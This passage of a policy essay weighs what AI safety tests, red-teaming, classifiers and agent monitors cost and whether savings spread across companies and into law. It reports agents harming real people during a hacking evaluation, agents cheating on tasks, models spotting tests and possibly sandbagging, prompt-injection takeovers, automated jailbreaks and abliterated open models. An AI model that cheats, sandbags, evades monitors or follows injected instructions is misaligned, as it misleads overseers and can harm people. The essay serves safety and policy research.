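where only models tested before the range becomes too easy count. Suppose a range costs $1 million to build, and 12 runs per model cost $2,000. If the range is useful for ten models, each test costs $102,000. If it is useful for only four, each costs $252,000. Halving the price of the runs would save $1,000 per model, so it is far more important to make a range last longer or to make it easier to extend. Zero Energy can still tell weaker models apart, and AISI plans to try it on other companies' models.

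Benchmarks are also expensive. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. Running them again costs little, but models now beat most benchmarks within months, so their cost per year of useful life is closer to that of a human trial than it first appears.

| Evaluation | Building it | Running it |
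|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About $0.4 million | Mostly computing |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | Mostly computing |
| Zero Energy | Five months | Median run of $168 or $429, depending on the model |
| Trial with 153 novices | Four people for over a year | Eight weeks in a laboratory, $1.9 million including the preparation |

Testers also have to keep dangerous tests under control. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its hacking evaluations. AISI then paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring its evaluations as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could not resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October.

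### Red-teaming and the price of a strong defence

Expert red-teaming becomes more expensive as safeguards improve. If attackers find a weakness once every *T* hours on average, the chance that they find none in *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*T*). This falls to 5% when *t* is about three times *T*. To be reasonably confident that a weakness takes more than 100 hours to find on average, a tester needs about 300 hours of failed attacks. At $150 an hour, that costs $45,000. For a safeguard meant to hold for 1,000 hours, the same confidence costs $450,000.

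The true cost may be higher, because attackers differ in skill and a team that has tried its best ideas may not find more jailbreaks by working longer. Automated attacks could lower the cost. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A method like this could do some of the specialists' work, and outsiders have at least as much reason as companies to develop it.

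### Telling a cheaper test from an easier one

A company passes a capability evaluation when its model fails to do the dangerous task being tested. It can then release the model sooner or with lighter safeguards. Many ways of making a test cheaper also make it easier to pass, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company wanted a lower cost or an easier test.

AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes how capable agents appear to be. For example, if it had stopped every run on Zero Energy at $100, it would have cut off at least half of the successful runs by each Astra model. With a $40 limit, it might have recorded no successes and concluded that the network was safe from these models.

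Doing fewer runs has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of its attempts. The chance that it never succeeds is 4% in 30 runs (0.9³⁰) and 59% in 5 runs. A company that cuts the number from 30 to 5 saves five sixths of the computing and will probably see nothing worrying. This can happen without anyone intending it, because every tester has to set some limit, and staff with a release date to meet will prefer the quicker of two reasonable tests.

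Cheap tests can also exaggerate a danger, which gives a company good reason to pay for a better test. A trial showing that a model gave novices little help might let a company relax restrictions like Claude Fable 5's on biology questions, and that could easily be worth $1.9 million. But a company gains nothing commercially by paying for a trial that might contradict a reassuring benchmark. Left to themselves, companies will probably use expensive tests more to correct false alarms than to find dangers that cheap tests missed.

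One reply is that customers and insurers reward companies for credible tests. Tech Policy Press compares AI with aviation and food, where customers buy partly because they trust the safety testing. A business that lets an AI agent into its systems will suffer if the agent misbehaves, so it should prefer a developer whose tests find faults. An insurer that covers the damage pays when tests miss a fault, so it can charge more for a model whose tests it doesn't trust.

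This should work fairly well for common, moderate losses, because customers and insurers can learn from experience which tests predict those losses. It works much less well for catastrophes. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons could be useless for years before anyone found out, and the damage from an attack could exceed what any insurer would cover.

Independent testers can supply some of the missing credibility, but a company may control what they publish. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from rivals, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its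 main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to take on trust, which is more than they know about a company's own tests.

Cheap tests are also losing credibility because recent models increasingly distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability. METR's *Notes* reports that Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found this when they compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests. The models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap, and more convincing environments take more work to build. This is mainly a problem for audits of hidden goals, but a model could also deliberately do badly on a capability test it recognises.

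### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise those assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it lets companies choose their tests and doesn't require outside testing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

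The European Union asks for more. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which also commits them to using independent outside evaluators in many cases. They don't have to use one if, for example, they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any. They must also give some outside evaluators free access to their models under the code.

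Under all these rules, companies pay for their own tests and for anyone they hire. The rules do not require them to fund independent groups that choose their own questions. The rules give companies a reason to keep testing, but in California and New York a company can comply with an easy test as long as it describes the test truthfully. The European standard is harder to satisfy with an easy test, because the state of the art can change. If outsiders publish a better test that companies can afford, a company that keeps using the old one will find it harder to argue that its methods are up to date.

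### Savings that would help independent testers

METR has about 30 people and is funded mainly by philanthropy. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that the AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Cheaper computing therefore saves METR very little, and it benefits much more from saving staff or contractor time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. A trial like Hong and colleagues' would use almost two fifths of one such budget.

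For testers who do pay for computing, or who have to wait days for each run, it helps to stop early when the answer is clear. To estimate a success rate to within 10 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

*n* = 3.84 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.1²

runs, where *p* is the true rate. That is about 96 runs for a task the model completes half the time and 18 for one it completes 5% of the time. AISI's free tool optstop uses this kind of difference, continuing where the result is uncertain and stopping where it is precise or stable enough. Unlike a lower limit on each run, a sound stopping rule doesn't make the test easier to pass.

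Reading what agents did can take longer than running them. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations in July 2026, so evaluators can't tell from a score alone whether a model solved a task as intended. AISI has since released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to check closely. Companies need such tools too, but they have little reason to adapt their own for outsiders who test models from several companies.

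Human trials would benefit most from sharing. Because most of the costs are fixed, one trial that tests four companies' models is far cheaper than four separate trials. Righetti suggests that companies could pool their contributions or that government institutes could run the trials, and imagines a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. The 2025 trial was a step in this direction. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

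A shared method would also save each new team from working out its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines, drawing on medicine, economics and other fields with long experience of trials. METR has also worked on standards for credible evaluations. If such standards specify how much computing to allow, how many runs to do and how to choose participants, a company that departs from them will have to explain why. Outsiders could then more easily see when a cheaper test is also easier to pass.

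Finally, independent testers need affordable monitors for their own agents. In September 2026, METR published a basic monitor that checks each action an agent takes during an evaluation and can block it, and described the gaps in the evidence that it works. OpenAI can afford to spend 20% of its agents' computing on monitoring and has engineers to reduce that share. A nonprofit that wants to run a hacking test has neither the money nor the engineers, so outside research on cheap monitors could help independent testers considerably more than the companies they test.

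## Whether savings made inside one company reach other companies and lawmakers

Anthropic's cheaper classifiers protect only Claude unless other developers can build something similar. The fourth premise of the redundancy argument is that they can, and that a regulator who wants to require a safeguard can count on the same saving. The premise is mostly true for the largest companies, whose engineers read each other's papers and have the resources to copy what works. It is less true for smaller developers, and lawmakers have hardly any cost figures that an outsider has checked.

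### What companies publish

Companies share their methods fairly freely. Cunningham and colleagues give the formula for training Anthropic's probe and many of the settings. For instance, they report that a quarter of the training examples was enough, and that the final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the larger classifier 45%. Kramár and colleagues offer DeepMind's work as a case study for other developers, and include a way to run an attention probe with little compute while a model is still generating text.

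Engineers at other companies would still have to repeat much of the work. In the main text of their paper, the Anthropic team announce no release of code, training data or trained classifiers. They built the cheap first classifier in their cascade from an internal model that outsiders can't get. They only briefly mention the improvements to the surrounding software that, together with a newer base model, cut the cost by a factor of three. Anthropic also reports costs mainly relative to its older classifiers, and DeepMind mainly relative to Gemini models. Other developers can use these ratios to choose a design, but not to set a budget.

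OpenAI has released two trained classifiers, described in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), that anyone may download, modify and use commercially. A developer gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI based the models on an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and disclosed that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its launches.

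The free models are about as accurate as Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives scores that combine the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. On a 2022 set of moderation examples, both free models scored 82.9% and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8%. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the free models scored 79.3% and 79.9%, and Safety Reasoner scored 81.3%.

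They are also slow and use a lot of computing. OpenAI's own system screens text with smaller classifiers first, but the release doesn't include those, so a small company has to find its own. If checking an exchange takes half as much computing as producing it, checking every exchange adds 50% to the company's computing. A good first screen that passes on only a tenth of exchanges cuts that to about 5%. Outside researchers could build and maintain such a screen for popular open models. OpenAI has little reason to do this for other companies because it already has its own.

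### What companies keep to themselves

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post based partly on conversations with current and former staff, collects evidence that all three leading companies leave some safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work is never published. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

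That last explanation probably accounts for most of the missing work on costs. A hundred small improvements to the software that runs a monitor may save more money than a new kind of probe, but they make a dull paper, so the savings can stay inside the company even if nobody is hiding them.

The post also suggests less innocent motives, though its author is unsure how much they matter. A company may want customers to think it is the only safe supplier, or want a head start if regulation tightens. It may also keep quiet about a technique that works but costs too much, since critics would ask why it wasn't using it. Making the technique cheap removes this last motive, so some work on cutting costs could lead companies to publish more.

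Companies also have reasons to share, since a disaster at one would frighten customers away from the others. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. From what the companies have made public, the agreement doesn't appear to cover the safeguards themselves.

### Why a probe works on only one model

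Even if Anthropic published its trained probe, another company couldn't simply install it. A linear probe's score is the weighted sum *w* · *h*, where *h* is the model's list of activations and *w* the probe's list of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the seventeenth activation in one model has no particular connection with the seventeenth in another. In the simplest case, a second model holds the same information in a rotated form, *Qh*. The weights then need the same rotation, because

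(*Qw*) · (*Qh*) = *w* · *h*.

The original weights would point in an effectively random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, so they are almost at right angles and the probe's score would be close to noise.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) confirmed this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer. Ordinary probes trained on one model did no better than chance on the other.

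The two researchers, who work at Qualcomm, then tried describing each text by its relation to a few hundred reference texts that every model reads. They measured the angle between the activations for the new text, *u*, and those for each reference text, *v*:

angle = arccos(*u* · *v* ÷ (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖))

Rotating a space doesn't change the angles in it, so a probe trained on angles has some chance of working on another model. Using it there only requires running the reference texts through the new model once, without labeling any of that model's answers.

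They tested this on probes that detect unsafe answers. Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe answer above a random safe one, so random guessing would score 50%. BeaverTails and Toxic-chat are collections of prompts.

| Where the probe was used | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| On the model it was trained on | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| On other models in the original group of six | 86.4% | 83.6% |
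| On OLMo 3 7B | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| On Gemma 3 12B | 63.0% | 72.6% |
| On GPT-OSS 20B | 57.5% | 66.9% |

The last three BeaverTails results are imprecise because those models gave very few unsafe answers. But a score near 60% is useless for a safeguard, and the losses grew when Bakker and Louizos limited false alarms to 10%. Anthropic calibrated its classifiers to a much stricter limit of 0.1%. Transfer may work better between related models. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters did almost as well on a Llama model with 70 billion as a probe trained on the larger model, although the task was answering exam questions, which is unrelated to safety. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports smaller losses within one model family, for probes that identify the important steps in a model's reasoning.

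If the method improves, a company could publish a working probe without revealing its model's activations. It might still decide not to, because attackers could practise on the probe, and the reference texts for a weapons classifier could be sensitive. For now, each developer has to train its own probe and pay people to attack it. At $150 an hour, the 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's final system would cost about $260,000. A developer with a thousandth of Anthropic's traffic would need about as much testing, so the published methods would save it a much smaller share of its total costs.

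### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can train a probe on its activations, but they can also run the model without one. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which third parties have altered to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests and then shared on platforms such as Hugging Face. Leaving out a probe is easier than altering a model in this way, because the probe is a separate classifier.

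Cheaper classifiers and monitors can help a business that hosts an open model and wants to protect its customers, but they do nothing about a user who runs the model themselves and wants the harmful answer. The developer can affect that user only before release, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data or withholding the weights. This limits how far savings at Anthropic or OpenAI can spread, whatever the companies publish. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed ones in capability.

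### How unevenly models behave

The security startup Gray Swan has published test results that show how much models still differ. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often each model cheated in 25 scenarios by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

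Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents get many opportunities to cheat in a day's work, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Given 100 opportunities, an agent would cheat about once at Astra's rate and 63 times at Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

These rates measure behaviour, not what any company spends on safety. A model can cheat often because its training rewarded cheating, even if its developer pays for excellent monitors. One test also doesn't rank companies by how careful they are. Gray Swan also tried to take over agents by hiding malicious instructions in the material they were reading. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on that test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*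 gives 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The results show that good behaviour at two companies has not become normal across the industry. Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, hopes publishing them will start a "race to the top". That may happen with cheating, because it annoys customers. Customers have less reason to favour a supplier that lowers the risk of a catastrophe, since they would share that risk with everyone else whichever supplier they chose. Getting all companies to reduce that risk is therefore more likely to require a law.

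### How a lower cost could help pass a law

If a legislator wants to require every large developer to monitor its agents, opponents will argue that monitoring is expensive, that it will slow down American companies and that small developers can't afford it. The legislator can answer them more easily if the cost is low and reliable figures show it. Those figures need to come from someone other than the companies, which have reason to exaggerate the cost if they oppose the rule or understate it if they want to burden their rivals.

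A low cost also helps after the law passes, because companies then save less by breaking it. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running agents, an expected penalty of $50 million would exceed the cost of monitoring at 2% overhead ($20 million) but not at 20% ($200 million).

Companies can lower the cost of safety measures themselves, but they don't supply independent figures for it. The 20% figure for monitoring agents, for example, is OpenAI's own estimate. An outside group could build a monitor for an open-weight model and report its overhead, false alarms and missed attacks, along with the fixed cost of training and testing it. Even if the monitor were no better than OpenAI's and OpenAI gained nothing from it, legislators would have a figure they could check and could see what a developer without OpenAI's engineers would have to pay. No company has much reason to produce that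 evidence, so the argument that outside research is redundant hardly applies to it.

### Acid rain

Such forecasts can be too high, as one was for the American law on acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit and let them trade permits. *A Fresh Look at the Benefits and Costs of the US Acid Rain Program* (Chestnut and Mills, 2005) estimates the programme's annual cost in 2010 at about $3 billion, less than half what the government forecast in 1990.

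Ellerman and Montero (1998), in *The Declining Trend in Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, traced much of the early fall in emissions to cheaper rail transport rather than better technology. The lower rates let Midwestern plants burn low-sulphur coal from the West. The nearest equivalent in AI is the falling price of small models, which makes classifiers cheaper without any safety research.

Forecasts of what a regulation will cost are often too high. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts with later estimates for 28 regulations. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for 3. Part of the reason is that firms didn't fully comply with some rules, so a rule that cost less than expected may also have achieved less.

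The acid rain case supports only part of the political argument. The hope of a lower cost helped persuade politicians to allow trading, but Congress passed the law when the forecast cost was still more than double the actual cost. It helped that compliance was easy to check. Plants had to measure their emissions continuously, and any plant that emitted more than its permits allowed paid $2,000 for each extra ton. No instrument measures the risk from an AI model this way.

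### Recent AI bills

Opponents and supporters of California's SB 1047 argued heavily over cost in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required developers to have a safety plan, a way to shut a model down and yearly outside audits. When critics complained about the cost, supporters replied that the largest companies had already promised to do much of this. Opponents feared that legal liability would deter start-ups and developers of open models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in risky settings. The estimate that pre-release tests would add 0.12% to the cost of training Gemini appeared two months after the veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

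The dispute has since moved to Congress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on July 23 and would give larger developers more duties. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion column, large developers would need yearly audits, and only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

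The fees would be trivial for companies of that size. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI took two years of specialist labour. If each year cost $500,000, the total would be $1 million, or 0.03% of the $3.3 billion a year that such a company spends on AI. The column's author worries about delay rather than fees, and imagines an industry with three qualified inspectors and a nine-month wait for each. The bill's sponsors also foresaw a shortage, since they would have a government watchdog study the supply of assessors every year. Tools that let each assessor examine more models would ease the shortage, and so would help this bill more than a cheaper classifier would.

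Some of the largest companies already accept part of the expense. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top executive endorsed mandatory outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo as saying that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. In September, the sponsors hoped for a November hearing.

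### Whether clear demands matter more than cheap ones

The measures with the broadest support are easy to describe, and outsiders can tell whether a company has complied with them, though they are not especially cheap. This fits Redwood Research's view that when a company acts to satisfy a regulator, whether a measure can be verified may matter more than what it costs. A law that required "adequate monitoring" would be hard to enforce even if monitoring were free. A researcher who wants to help lawmakers might therefore do more good by defining what counts as monitoring an agent, and how to test it, than by cutting the overhead of monitoring from 20% to 10%.

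Nobody can estimate the cost of a vague demand, so opponents can name almost any figure. Once researchers specify a monitor's coverage and the share of attacks it must catch, they can also measure the cost of meeting that standard.

Companies are starting to write some of these standards themselves. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices in September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating the right to test each other's commercial models. Such tests could show how a rival's model behaves, but not what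 its safeguards cost to run.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, warns against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". Large companies can easily afford standards with high fixed costs, but such standards would keep out smaller competitors. Independent figures on a standard's cost to a small developer would help a regulator notice this.

### How savings could backfire

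A company can spend what it saves on more capable models, especially if its commercial incentives already determine how much it spends on safety. Cutting the overhead of monitoring AI agents from 20% to 1% would let the same amount of computing support about 19% more of the agents' work. If the company's computing triples every year, that is a one-time gain equal to about two months of growth. A law requiring companies to spend a fixed share of their computing on safety would keep the savings there, but a company could comply by running a wasteful monitor. A rule requiring a certain level of coverage and detection would avoid that problem, but would let companies spend the savings as they like.

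If only careful companies adopt new safeguards, they slow down, lose customers and investors, and fall behind careless ones. Without regulation, safety research could therefore leave a less careful company in the lead than before. This is a serious objection to research that produces expensive new measures. Making an existing measure cheaper has the opposite effect, because it helps only the companies that use it. A careful company whose monitors add a 20% overhead gets 83 units of agents' work from 100 units of computing, while a rival without monitors gets 100. With a 1% overhead, the careful company gets 99. Lower costs make a law easier to comply with but don't replace it, since the rival still has no monitors.

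The warning-signs argument is harder to answer. A cheap monitor that prevents small accidents also removes pressure for other precautions, which may leave the world less prepared for a large accident. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that accidents push companies to take more precautions. The evidence that accidents lead to legislation is weaker. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, but the bill grew out of a draft they had published on June 4, before the break-in.

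Monitors also produce warning signs. When OpenAI's monitors caught a model reaching the internet in September, the public learned of the failure without anyone suffering a break-in. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report safety incidents, and cheaper monitoring would give them more incidents to report. A near miss probably moves politicians less than real damage does, but waiting for damage means accepting that some people will be harmed and relying on the first large accident being recoverable.

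This argument is also in tension with the claim that outside work is redundant. If a company would have built the same cheap monitor a month later, the outside version prevents only a month's worth of accidents and removes very little pressure for regulation. Outside work can substantially weaken that pressure only if it prevents many accidents that the companies would have allowed.
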